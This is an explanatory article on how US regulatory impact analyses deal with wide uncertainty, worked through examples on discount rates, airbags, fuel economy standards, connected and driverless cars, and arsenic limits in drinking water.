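# How regulatory impact analyses handle order-of-magnitude uncertainty about emerging technologies

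## What a regulatory impact analysis is and why its estimates can differ a hundredfold

A regulatory impact analysis is a government agency's estimate of the costs and benefits of a rule and its alternatives, made before the rule is issued. The agency forecasts what would happen with and without the rule, and puts a money value on as much of the difference as it can. When a hazard is familiar, past records let analysts estimate most of the numbers closely. New technologies have few such records, so careful analysts can reach benefit estimates that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. Regulators faced this problem with airbags, industrial chemicals and new drugs, and now face it with AI.

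### Who must write one, and when

In the United States, the general requirement for regulatory impact analysis comes from presidents rather than Congress. It dates from Executive Order 12291, which Ronald Reagan signed on 17 February 1981. Agencies had to analyse every "major" rule, including any with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, and, where the law left them a choice, could not issue a rule whose costs exceeded its benefits. Bill Clinton replaced the order on 30 September 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs. He kept the $100 million line but softened the test, requiring agencies to make "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs, while recognising that some of both are hard to quantify. This matters for rules with uncertain effects because an agency can now decide that benefits it cannot measure justify the measured costs.

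The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), polices the requirement. Its acting head set out the procedure in a memorandum of April 2025, Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*. Agencies list their planned actions and OIRA decides which ones are "significant". For those, the agency submits a complete draft with its analysis, waits up to 90 days, and may not publish until the review ends. OIRA can return a draft whose analysis is inadequate, but it rarely needs to. By the monthly counts in Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, the office finished 114 reviews in the last three months of 2025 and returned none, while 99 of the drafts came out changed. (The counts give no idea of how large the changes were.)

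Clark wrote for agencies previously outside the system, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Executive Order 14215 brought them in and exempted only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The agencies had four days to comply.

The depth of the analysis depends on the rule's expected economic effects. If they exceed $100 million a year, the agency must follow Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how to do a regulatory impact analysis. If they exceed $1 billion a year, the guidance also requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. The agency therefore needs a rough forecast of those effects before it knows how careful its analysis must be.

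The European Commission prepares impact assessments for initiatives with significant economic, social or environmental effects, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the drafts. British departments do similar work for their own regulations, using the Treasury's Green Book.

### Circular A-4 since 2003

OMB issued Circular A-4 on 17 September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023, under Joe Biden (OMB 2023). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version set a default discount rate of 2 percent, encouraged agencies to count effects outside the United States, and kept a recommendation that they consider giving more weight to costs and benefits that fall on poorer people. Cordes (2026), one of eight outside reviewers of the draft, agreed in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the old text needed updating but doubted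 several of the changes. Cordes wanted agencies to show separately who gains and who loses, because a weighted total combines efficiency and fairness in one number from which readers can't separate the two.

The revised Circular A-4 applied to most final rules for only about a month. It took effect for proposed rules on 1 March 2024 and for most final rules on 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked the Biden order behind the revision. Eleven days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) ordered a return to the 2003 text. OMB did not immediately reverse the similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, the companion guidance for federal spending, which Robinson noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* was still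 in place.

The 2003 text remains in force, but the administration has changed a good deal around it:

- Agencies must offset the cost of a new rule by removing costs from at least ten old ones, as far as the law allows, under OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025). The offset counts costs, so a rule with benefits far above its costs needs one too.
- A memorandum of October 2025, OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, put a presumptive limit of 28 days on the review of deregulatory actions that have a factual record behind them.
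- In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency gave up its practice of putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, as Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported.
- OIRA's guidance of July 2026 concerned public participation in its reviews, according to Petersen (2026), in *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations*.

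A law firm's summary of the October memorandum, Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*, lists the uncertainty of the projections behind past rules among the considerations that agencies can use to justify repeal. Stawasz's *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis* called the faster track lopsided and disputed the special benefits that the memorandum attributes to deregulation. The reasoning about uncertainty seems weak. If an old forecast was very uncertain, the true benefits could be far larger than the agency thought, or just as easily far smaller, so a wide range alone is not a reason to keep or repeal the rule.

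People still disagree about which rules the requirement should cover. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026) excerpts an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that OIRA's method is poorly suited to tax and benefit rules because it sets aside the transfers of money that are the purpose of such rules.

### The parts of an analysis

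OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, lists the steps of an analysis in a fixed order. Suppose, for example, that a new kind of home battery sometimes starts fatal fires, and an agency wants to require manufacturers to add a cut-off switch.

**Need.** The agency first explains why the market will not fix the problem on its own. Here, buyers cannot judge the fire risk, and a fire can spread to neighbours who never bought a battery. Clark asks agencies to measure the market failure rather than assume it, and warns that if they find no failure, positive net benefits may mean the analysis omits some costs.

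The **baseline** is the forecast of the world without the rule. It covers how many batteries people will buy and how many makers would add the switch anyway. If half of them would, the rule causes only about half the benefits and half the costs.

The agency also sets a time horizon. OIRA advises making it long enough to cover all the important effects, but no longer than the agency can reasonably predict. For a technology that changes every year or two, it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

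The agency compares its preferred option with alternatives, including at least one stricter and one looser option. It might consider a warning label, a later compliance date, or a performance standard, which sets a maximum fire rate and lets makers choose how to meet it.

**Costs** include the switch itself, the government's expenses, people's time, and the loss to people who don't buy because of the higher price. They also include countervailing risks, which are new dangers that a rule creates. For example, the switch might cut the power to someone's medical equipment.

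The agency lists fewer deaths as the first benefit, then any co-benefits, which are benefits that don't come from reducing the hazard the rule targets. It sorts both costs and benefits into those it can express in money, those it can count but not price, and those it can only describe.

US agencies price the deaths using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is therefore $100 ÷ 0.00001, or $10 million. US agencies use roughly this figure, and some go higher. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

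A dollar of benefit in thirty years counts for less than a dollar today, and the discount rate determines how much less. The present value of a sum B that arrives in t years, at a yearly rate r, is B ÷ (1 + r)^t. Cordes recounts that OMB first recommended 10 percent and lowered the default to 7 percent in 1992. Under the 2003 circular, agencies report results at both 7 percent, roughly what private capital earns, and 3 percent, roughly the rate at which savers trade present for future consumption.

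| Discount rate | $1 million in 30 years is worth today | $1 million in 100 years is worth today |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (OMB's original default) | $57,000 | $73 |
| 7% (2003 circular, upper rate) | $131,000 | $1,150 |
| 3% (2003 circular, lower rate) | $412,000 | $52,000 |
| 2% (2023 circular) | $552,000 | $138,000 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7 percent to 2 percent multiplies the present value of a benefit a century away by about 120, so two analysts who agree on every fact about batteries and fires can still differ a hundredfold. Economic theory does not settle the rate. The British government derives its 3.5 percent by adding a rate of pure impatience (1.5 percent) to the product of expected growth (2 percent) and a factor for how fast extra income loses its value to people (1.0). Cordes points out that different assumptions give different answers, and prefers a default of about 3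 percent for the United States, with 2 percent and 4 or 5 percent as alternatives.

**Net benefits** are total benefits minus total costs. Unless a statute says otherwise, the agency should choose the alternative with the largest net benefits. OIRA cautions that this figure can mislead if read alone when important effects have not been given a money value.

### Why the range explodes

A benefit estimate is usually the product of several factors. For the battery rule, these are the number of people exposed, the yearly risk to each person, the share of that risk the switch removes, and the value of each death avoided.

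| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 3.3 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Deaths per million people per year | 0.83 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Share of risk removed | 7% | 20% | 60% |
| Value per death avoided | $3.3 million | $10 million | $30 million |

The central figures give 25 deaths a year without the switch, 5 of which it prevents, for a benefit of $50 million a year. Now suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that each true value lies within a factor of three of the central one, in either direction. Suppose too that the four errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. (For the share removed this is only an approximation, since a share cannot pass 100 percent.)

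Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of four equal errors has a standard deviation √4 = 2 times that of one. Doubling a distance on the logarithmic scale squares the factor, so threefold uncertainty in each factor makes the product uncertain about ninefold (3² = 9) in either direction. The 90 percent range therefore runs from $5.6 million to $450 million, an 81-fold spread. In general, if n independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of k, their product is uncertain by a factor of k^√n. A fifth such factor would widen the total spread to about 136-fold.

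An analyst who instead multiplies all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gets a much wider range. The factors of three compound to 3⁴ = 81 in each direction, so the range runs from $0.6 million to $4 billion. That is far wider than the range of likely benefits. Under the same assumptions, the chance that all four factors reach their upper limits together is 1 in 160,000. Other combinations can produce a product as large, but the chance of a benefit above $4 billion is still only about 1 in 2,000.

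That conclusion assumes the factors are independent, which is often doubtful for a new technology. A battery that sells faster than expected may also reach careless installers, which would raise exposure and risk together. If every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 32 in either direction, instead of 9. If the factors are perfectly correlated, the stacked range is correct.

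The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. The $50 million is a median, so the true benefit is as likely to be above it as below. The mean is about $122 million because the upper tail stretches much further than the lower. If the switch costs $80 million a year in total, the rule loses money on the median estimate but gains $42 million on the mean. It is therefore worth having on average, even though it has only about a 36 percent chance of paying for itself. If an agency publishes a single "best estimate" without saying whether it is the median or the mean, readers can't tell whether the rule's expected benefits exceed its costs.

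If makers pay a fixed sum per battery, costs and benefits both rise in proportion to the number of batteries, so uncertainty about how many people are exposed doesn't affect whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs. The three remaining uncertain factors make the ratio of benefits to costs uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction.

### Risk, disagreement and deep uncertainty

All of this arithmetic assumes that somebody can estimate the "threefold", which is sometimes possible. An insurer with decades of records on gas boilers cannot predict which house will burn next year but can predict fairly accurately how many will. Economists call this risk, meaning that the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are based on data.

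Expert disagreement is harder to handle. Suppose one engineer estimates the battery's yearly death risk at 1 in a million and another at 100 in a million, and both have defensible models. Equal weights give an average of 50.5 in a million, which neither engineer believes. If the first engineer's estimate gets nine times the weight of the second's, the average falls to 10.9 in a million. The agency can still calculate an average, but the result depends on how much it trusts each expert.

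Uncertainty is deep when analysts cannot give probabilities, or when they disagree on them and have no defensible way to weight the rival views. This can happen when nobody yet understands how the fires start. Some theorists argue that a decision-maker always has probabilities, but an agency that makes them up will struggle to defend them to a sceptical reader.

A new technology tends to bring all three at once. It has little or no accident record, and a short record without accidents doesn't show much about the risk. If 100,000 people live with the battery for a year and nobody dies, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the yearly risk of death is still about 3 in 100,000 (for zero events in N trials, the bound is about 3 ÷ N). That is twelve times the central estimate in the table, and a risk of zero is also consistent with the record.

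Uptake is also unknown, so the baseline is partly a guess about what people will buy and how they will use it. The design keeps changing too. At the central risk, there would be one death every four years in a population of 100,000, and the makers may be selling a different battery by then.

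## Forecasting how a technology will be used: airbags, fuel economy and driverless cars

The benefits of a vehicle rule depend heavily on what drivers, buyers and manufacturers do after an agency issues it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has forecast that behaviour since the 1970s, and some of its forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Airbags and unworn seat belts

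In 1977 NHTSA expected passive restraints to save about 9,000 lives a year once every car had them. These were airbags and self-fastening belts, which protect occupants without any action on their part. General Motors had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, so estimates of how well airbags worked came largely from crash tests and engineering judgement.

The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement, but the Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983) that it had not justified doing so, and the Department of Transportation issued a new rule in July 1984. NHTSA now estimated that airbags without belts would save roughly 3,800 to 8,600 lives a year. The range came mostly from uncertainty about how well airbags worked, since an airbag alone might cut the risk of death by 20 to 40 percent. Automatic belts were the cheaper way to comply, but people could unhook them,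 and most of the fifteenfold range in their estimated benefit came from uncertainty about how many people would use them. NHTSA expected them to save about 500 to 1,000 lives a year if 20 percent of people used them, and about 5,000 to 7,500 if 70 percent did.

Belt use matters for airbags too, because someone who already wears a belt has less to gain from a bag. Suppose D front-seat occupants would die each year if nobody had either. A share u wear belts, which prevent a share b of deaths. Airbags then prevent a share a of deaths among the unbelted, and a share c of the deaths that remain among the belted. The lives that airbags save are:

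D × [(1 − u) × a + u × (1 − b) × c]

In the table, b is 45 percent and c is 10 percent, and the other inputs change one after another. The figures are illustrative, though the two levels of belt use are close to actual use in the early 1980s and mid-1990s.

| Assumptions | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| D = 25,000; 12.5% wear belts; airbags prevent 30% of unbelted deaths | 6,700 |
| Same, but 65% wear belts | 3,500 |
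| Airbags also prevent only 14% of unbelted deaths | 2,100 |
| D is also a fifth lower | 1,700 |

No single change cuts the benefit by more than half, but together they divide it by four.

*Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham, 2002) found that these same three errors were the most important in the 1984 inputs. NHTSA had overestimated how effective airbags were, overestimated the baseline death and injury rates, and underestimated how many people would wear seat belts. Putting 1997 values into the 1984 model made the model invalid, so the researchers instead put the 1984 values into a cost-effectiveness model published in 1997. Airbags had turned out to be less cost-effective than the 1984 values implied, though Thompson and colleagues still judged them a reasonable investment in safety. The errors therefore favoured the rule, whereas critics often suspect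 regulatory analysis of a bias against safety rules.

The rule itself helped make the forecast inaccurate. The department had promised to drop the airbag requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws, which gave carmakers a reason to lobby for such laws. By the end of 1995 every state except New Hampshire had some kind of belt law, and NHTSA estimated belt use at 58 to 68 percent, up from 11 percent in 1980. Too few of the laws met the department's conditions, so the airbag requirement survived, but higher belt use had left fewer deaths and injuries for airbags to prevent.

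The forecasts also failed to predict a serious harm to children. To stop an unbelted adult in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, an airbag has to inflate with enough force to kill a child sitting close to the dashboard or a baby in a rear-facing seat. Federal investigators attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags, more than half of them children. Many died in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived. The assumption that adults would not wear belts therefore overstated the benefits of airbags and led to a requirement for more forceful ones. NHTSA allowed gentler airbags in 1997 and later required designs that adjust to the occupant.

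The early record was probably too small to reveal this. According to figures in Science Serving Society's comparison of airbag costs and benefits, about 520,000 of some 75 million airbags on the road deployed in 1996, or roughly 1 in 140. At that rate, 10,000 airbags would have produced about 70 deployments a year, few of them with a small child in front. Carmakers had warned about children sitting too close, but nobody had the data to estimate the risk. *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints*, a chapter of a 1982 review for Congress, described how analysts usually mention such effects but leave them out of the final sum.

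### Fuel economy standards that kept changing sign

Congress created fuel economy standards in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. Each manufacturer's new vehicles must meet a minimum average miles per gallon, which NHTSA must set at the "maximum feasible" level. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later added matching limits on greenhouse gases. Over the past decade, the government has changed its position several times on whether stricter standards are worth their cost.

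| Analysis | Discount rate | Net benefits of the stricter standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 assessment | 3% | +$88 billion |
| 2018 proposal | 3% | −$176 billion |
| 2020 final rule | 3% | +$13 billion |
| 2020 final rule | 7% | −$16 billion |
| 2025 proposal | 3% | −$24 billion |
| 2025 proposal | 7% | −$22 billion |

The standards, model years and dollar values differ from row to row, so only the signs and rough sizes are comparable.

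The 2016 assessment covered standards for model years 2022 to 2025. EPA confirmed them in January 2017. It estimated that they would add $600 to the cost of an average vehicle and bring $2,200 in benefits, including $1,400 in fuel savings, according to ICCT's *Flawed benefit-cost analysis behind the U.S. rollback* (2019). In August 2018, under a new president, the two agencies proposed to freeze the standards at their 2020 level and reported that the existing standards would do more harm than good.

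*Flawed Analyses of US Auto Fuel Economy Standards* (Bento, Gillingham and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) traced the reversal. Estimated benefits had risen from $190 billion to $326 billion, but estimated costs had risen much more, from $102 billion to $502 billion.

The biggest mistake they identified concerned the size of the fleet. NHTSA's new model of when people scrap old cars forecast that a freeze would leave 6 million fewer vehicles on the road in 2029. Standard economics predicts a larger fleet, because looser standards make new cars cheaper, which lowers the price of competing used cars, and people end up owning more cars. In the 2018 forecast, the smaller fleet meant 2.4 percent less driving and therefore fewer crashes, a benefit the agencies valued at $90.7 billion. With the fleet held constant, that benefit falls to almost nothing.

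In their 2018 analysis, the agencies also doubled their estimate of the rebound effect, the extra driving people do because a more efficient car costs less per mile. They assumed it would cancel 20 percent of the expected fuel saving, up from 10 percent, although recent studies had pointed to smaller effects. The change hardly affected net benefits, because the value people get from additional trips roughly offsets the cost of additional crashes. But it doubled the number of deaths linked to the extra driving, which contributed to the claim that a freeze would save 12,700 lives.

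Estimated technology costs more than doubled. The agencies had removed some cheaper engine options, assumed that automakers redesign their vehicles less often, and raised the cost of electrified vehicles by 20 to 50 percent. As a result, they expected 24 percent of 2025 vehicles to need a strong hybrid system, in which an electric motor supplies much of the power, compared with 2.6 percent in the 2016 assessment. They also left out most of the credits that automakers can trade or save, some of which the law forbids NHTSA to consider. About 12 percent of the difference in costs came from freezing the standards a year earlier.

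Baselines had already caused problems in 2016, when EPA's cost estimate was less than half of NHTSA's for much the same standards. This was partly because EPA assumed that California and other states would keep requiring electric cars regardless of the federal standards, which left fewer costs to attribute to those standards.

Bento and colleagues corrected the fleet size and restored a global count of climate damage, which cut the net benefit of the freeze from $176 billion to $64 billion. With those corrections, the freeze would still have a net benefit unless technology costs were at least 26 percent lower than the 2018 estimate. The researchers thought they were, since even the 2016 estimate was probably too high, and with the 2016 costs the stricter standards do much better than the freeze. The dispute was therefore mainly about a forecast of engineering costs several years ahead, which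 both sides had some reason to doubt.

The agencies revised their models before issuing the final rule in April 2020. They replaced the freeze with increases of 1.5 percent a year, and the estimated number of lives saved fell to about 3,300. The estimated net effect of loosening the standards was now so close to zero that its sign depended on the discount rate. A looser standard makes a car cheaper to buy but increases fuel costs for years afterwards. For example, a buyer might save $950 on the price but spend $100 more on fuel in each of the next 13 years. The extra fuel cost has a present value of $1,064 at a 3 percent discount rate, so the buyer loses overall, but only $836 at 7 percent, so the buyer gains.

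### The latest reversal

Joe Biden ordered a review in 2021, and NHTSA (2021) proposed raising fuel economy standards by 8 percent a year. NHTSA (2022) then chose increases of 8 percent for two years and 10 percent for model year 2026. A 2024 rule extended the standards to 2031. According to *Trump Administration Guts Mile-Per-Gallon Auto Rule* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, the 2024 rule would have saved 64 billion gallons of petrol and $35 billion for consumers.

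Eighteen months after that rule, NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) estimated that, at a 3 percent discount rate, loosening the standards would avoid $109 billion in costs and give up $85 billion in benefits, for a net benefit of $24 billion.

NHTSA estimates that the average buyer of a 2031 vehicle would save $925 in technology and spend $1,431 more on fuel. That looks like a bad deal unless the buyer gets something else in return. NHTSA used to assume that buyers consider only 25 to 30 percent of future fuel savings when they choose a car, so a standard helped them by correcting for their short-sightedness. It now thinks they knowingly prefer comfort, performance or space, and counts the loss of those features as a cost of strict standards. The studies it cites suggest that buyers consider at least half of the savings, and perhaps all of them. This undermines the old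 assumption but is much weaker evidence of what the other features are worth, and NHTSA concedes that its estimate of their value is probably incomplete.

The 2025 baseline seems more questionable than the arithmetic built on it. Congress had set the fine for missing the standards to zero in July 2025, yet NHTSA assumed that without the repeal every manufacturer would still make "all practicable effort" to comply. If manufacturers would ignore a standard that carries no penalty, repealing it would save little and cost little. The law also required NHTSA to leave fully electric cars out of the calculation, so its simulated manufacturers met the old standards mainly by building strong hybrids, which reached 80 percent of new vehicles in 2031.

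ACEEE (2026), an energy-efficiency group, objected to a baseline without plug-in vehicles. The carmakers had a different complaint about forecasts of electric sales. In its *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that plug-in vehicles made up only 6.05 percent of the model year 2024 market, excluding companies that sell only plug-ins, such as Tesla.

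To its credit, NHTSA published the results of changing its assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Net benefits of loosening the standards (3%) |
|---|---|
| Central case | $24.0 billion |
| High oil price | $19.6 billion |
| Low oil price | $36.1 billion |
| Buyers pay for technology that repays its cost within five years | $17.8 billion |
| Buyers pay nothing extra for fuel economy | $37.4 billion |
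| Vehicle sales respond weakly to price | $17.5 billion |
| Vehicle sales respond strongly to price | $37.0 billion |
| Vehicle weight has a low effect on crash deaths | $1.3 billion |
| Vehicle weight has a high effect on crash deaths | $46.7 billion |

The more buyers would pay for efficient cars without a standard, the less difference the standard makes. The results vary most with the estimated link between vehicle weight and crash deaths. NHTSA's central estimate is that looser standards would prevent 1,567 deaths by 2050, but across the statistical range for that link, the result runs from 3,402 deaths prevented to 272 deaths added. The agency notes that the underlying estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

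The choice of accounting period makes an even bigger difference. The $24 billion figure covers the lifetimes of vehicles built up to model year 2031. If NHTSA instead counts all vehicles on the road from 2024 to 2050, the figure is $102.8 billion.

In an appendix, NHTSA tried a second method, based on how car markets behave rather than on engineering projections, and again found in favour of looser standards. This is only a partly independent check on the first result, because both methods start from the same view of what buyers want.

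In February 2026 EPA abandoned its side of the system, and its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) provided the supporting analysis. NHTSA's administrator signed the final fuel economy rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on 25 September. The target for 2031 fell from 50.4 miles per gallon to 34.9, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026).

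The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*, said the initiative would save $1,300 per vehicle and 1,900 lives, and credited the lives saved to higher sales of new cars. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the December analysis, in which NHTSA expected only about 47,000 extra sales in 2031 and attributed its safety results mainly to people driving less.

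NPR reported that petrol cost close to $4.50 a gallon on the day of the announcement. Muller (2026), in *Cheaper cars, costlier commutes*, called the timing awkward. Fuel prices may fall again well before 2031, but the higher they are, the larger the lost fuel savings.

### Cars that talk to each other and cars that drive themselves

For airbags and fuel economy, NHTSA at least had decades of crash and sales records for ordinary cars, but it had much less data for the next two technologies.

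In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed that every new car carry a short-range radio to broadcast its position and speed, so that other cars could warn their drivers of a collision. It expected the rule to save roughly 1,000 to 1,400 lives a year by the early 2050s, at a cost of $2 billion to $5 billion a year. Because there was no crash record for the technology, NHTSA took the number of existing crashes of the relevant types and used simulations and trials to estimate how many of them a warning would prevent. The proposal required the radio but not the warning software, which NHTSA assumed carmakers would add voluntarily, about as quickly as they had adopted earlier driver aids.

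A radio is useless unless the other car has one too. If a share p of vehicles carry it, both cars have one in about p² of encounters between two cars. Suppose all new cars have the radio and a fifteenth of the fleet is replaced each year. After five years, a third of cars are equipped, but a ninth of encounters are covered. After ten years, the figures are two-thirds and four-ninths. The costs begin with the first car sold, so the net benefits depend on the speed of the rollout and the discount rate.

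NHTSA never had a chance to test the forecast. The Federal Communications Commission gave more than half of the reserved radio band to other uses in 2020, and NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023.

For the 2022 rule on occupant protection in driverless vehicles, NHTSA needed a much smaller forecast. Existing standards specified where airbags and belts must go relative to a driver's seat and a steering wheel, which a vehicle built to drive itself may not have. NHTSA rewrote them so that such a vehicle could comply while giving its passengers the same protection as before. It counted the equipment that makers could leave out, without estimating whether the software drives safely. When it proposed the rule in 2020, it put the saving at $5.8 billion in the year 2050.

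That number depends on a guess about sales three decades away, so it is a very unreliable prediction. But the decision barely depends on it because, as with the number of home batteries, sales affect the size of the net benefit but not its sign, as long as the passengers are as well protected.

The 2026 proposals follow the same approach. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Drops Old Reporting Requirements*, a digest of federal notices, lists one that would adapt the standards for windscreen wipers and defrosting to vehicles without manual controls, and another that would drop the display showing which gear the vehicle is in. The case for dropping the display doesn't depend on crash data, because a passenger in the back has no use for it.

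A rule on how safely the vehicle must drive would need a lot of that data. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. By the same 3 ÷ N bound as for the home battery, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death for analysts to be 95 percent confident that it beats that average. Crashes that injure people are far more common, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles, but then the analyst has to assume that fewer injuries mean proportionally fewer deaths. After every major software update, the analyst also has to judge how much of the old record still applies.

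### Checking a baseline

An assessor can learn a good deal about a forecast like these without rebuilding the model.

The assessor can **vary uptake** by asking for model runs with far fewer and far more users than the agency expects, and check whether the sign of the net benefits changes. It wouldn't for the 2022 rule, but it might for the radios, because their benefits grow with the square of uptake while their costs grow in proportion to it. Compliance is also a kind of uptake, and the 2025 fuel analysis omits an obvious run in which manufacturers ignore a standard that carries no fine.

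It helps to vary the assumptions about behaviour, both in the forecast without the rule and in the one with it. The 1984 airbag estimate would have looked very different with belt use at 65 percent. It also helps to change several assumptions together. None of the 2025 cases in the table above turns the net benefit negative, but NHTSA changed only one assumption in each. Using the low estimate for vehicle weight reduces the central net benefit by $22.7 billion, and using the high oil price reduces it by $4.4 billion. If the two effects add, loosening the standards has a net cost of about $3 billion.

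A forecast of how widely a technology will be used can be checked against how quickly earlier technologies spread. In NHTSA's 2025 baseline, strong hybrids reach 80 percent of new vehicles by 2031. Toyota began selling the Prius in the United States in 2000, and by 2024 hybrids still had only about a tenth of the market. Airbags, backed by a federal requirement, spread much faster, from a rarity in 1987 to more than half of new cars by 1992. But a pair of airbags cost about $410 and didn't change the rest of the car, while a hybrid system replaces much of the powertrain, so the slower growth of hybrids to date is probably the better guide.

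## Estimating harm from thin evidence: arsenic, mercury, asbestos and other chemicals

Doctors usually can't tell whether arsenic, tobacco or chance caused a case of bladder cancer. An agency that wants to limit a chemical therefore has to estimate the number of victims indirectly, mostly from studies of people or animals that took in far more of it than the public does.

### From doses to deaths

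Toxicologists summarise such studies in a dose-response curve, which gives the added risk of a disease at each level of exposure. The data mostly cover high doses, because the effects of low doses are too small to detect. To estimate how many cases a rule would prevent, the analyst extends the curve down to the doses ordinary people get, reads off the change in risk, and multiplies it by the number of people exposed.

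An invented example shows how much depends on that extension. Researchers follow two groups of 10,000 people for life. One group drinks water with 400 micrograms of a contaminant per litre, and the other drinks water with 225. About 100 people in each group would have died of the relevant cancers anyway. The 400-microgram group has 200 extra deaths. If risk is proportional to dose, the 225-microgram group should have about 112 extra deaths. If the contaminant is harmless up to 50 micrograms and risk rises in a straight line from there, that group should have 100. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 14 in either direction, so the study can't show which curve is right.

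A regulator now proposes to cut the contaminant from 20 to 10 micrograms in the water of a million people. If risk follows the straight line, this lowers each person's lifetime risk by 5 in 10,000, which prevents 500 deaths over a 70-year lifetime, or about 7 a year. The table values each death avoided at $6.1 million, the figure EPA used in 2001.

| Shape of the curve below 50 micrograms | Deaths avoided per year | Yearly benefit |
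|---|---|---|
| Straight line down to zero | 7.1 | $44 million |
| A fifth as steep as the straight line | 1.4 | $9 million |
| Threshold at 50 micrograms | 0 | $0 |

If treating the water costs $20 million a year, the rule's benefits cover its cost only if the straight line is right. Researchers could test this directly by comparing people who drink water at 20 micrograms with people whose water is clean, but they would need to follow about 160,000 people in each group for life to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect that the straight line predicts.

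The evidence on real chemicals fits many more curves than these. In *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2001), the law professor Cass Sunstein quotes a toxicology textbook in which models that all fit the same evidence give low-dose risks that differ by a factor of 70,000.

US agencies normally assume that the harm from a cancer-causing substance is proportional to the dose, however small. This has some biological basis, because a chemical that reacts directly with DNA might do harm in this way. The assumption also reflects a policy of preferring to overestimate a risk rather than underestimate it. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objects that this contradicts the oldest principle of toxicology, that the dose makes the poison. The objection is reasonable for many substances, but it doesn't help an analyst find the threshold below which a substance is harmless.

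### Arsenic in drinking water

Arsenic gets into groundwater mainly from rock. The US limit for arsenic in drinking water, 50 micrograms per litre, dated from 1942, and in 1996 Congress told EPA to replace it (Tiemann, *Arsenic in Drinking Water*, Congressional Research Service, 2001). EPA proposed a limit of 5 in June 2000, but its final rule, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance*, published on 22 January 2001, set the limit at 10.

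Laboratory animals don't respond to arsenic in a way that helps predict human cancer, so EPA relied on death records from 42 villages in Taiwan with heavily contaminated wells. Nobody knew how much arsenic each villager had drunk, so researchers assigned everyone in a village the median arsenic level of its wells, although neighbours could be using wells with very different levels. The villagers were also poor and badly nourished, and they cooked their rice and sweet potatoes in the well water.

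The main American study, from Utah, found no excess of bladder or lung cancer at levels of 14 to 166 micrograms. But its subjects were Mormons, who smoke and drink little, and the researchers compared them with the state's whole population. When EPA instead compared people within the study, the results were consistent both with no effect and with the effect predicted from the Taiwanese data.

Several expert panels had told EPA that the true dose-response curve probably falls below the straight line at low doses, because arsenic seems to damage DNA only indirectly. EPA kept the straight line because nobody knew how arsenic causes cancer, and without that nobody could say how far below the line the curve should be.

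| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Cancer deaths avoided per year | Yearly benefits | Yearly costs (3% discount rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10–11 | $66–75 million | $67 million |
| 10 | 21–30 | $140–198 million | $180 million |
| 5 | 29–54 | $191–356 million | $415 million |
| 3 | 33–74 | $214–491 million | $698 million |

At a 7 percent discount rate, the cost of the 10-microgram limit rises to $206 million, more than even the high estimate of its benefits. The differences between successive limits are more informative than the totals. Tightening the limit from 20 to 10 micrograms would add $114 million a year in costs and $73 million to $122 million in benefits. Tightening it from 10 to 5 would add another $234 million in costs and $52 million to $158 million in benefits.

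On these figures, a limit of 20 looks about as good as a limit of 10, or slightly better. EPA preferred 10 partly because it had counted only bladder and lung cancer. It listed other cancers, heart disease, and lung and nerve damage as benefits it could not quantify, so the choice between 10 and 20 depended largely on those effects.

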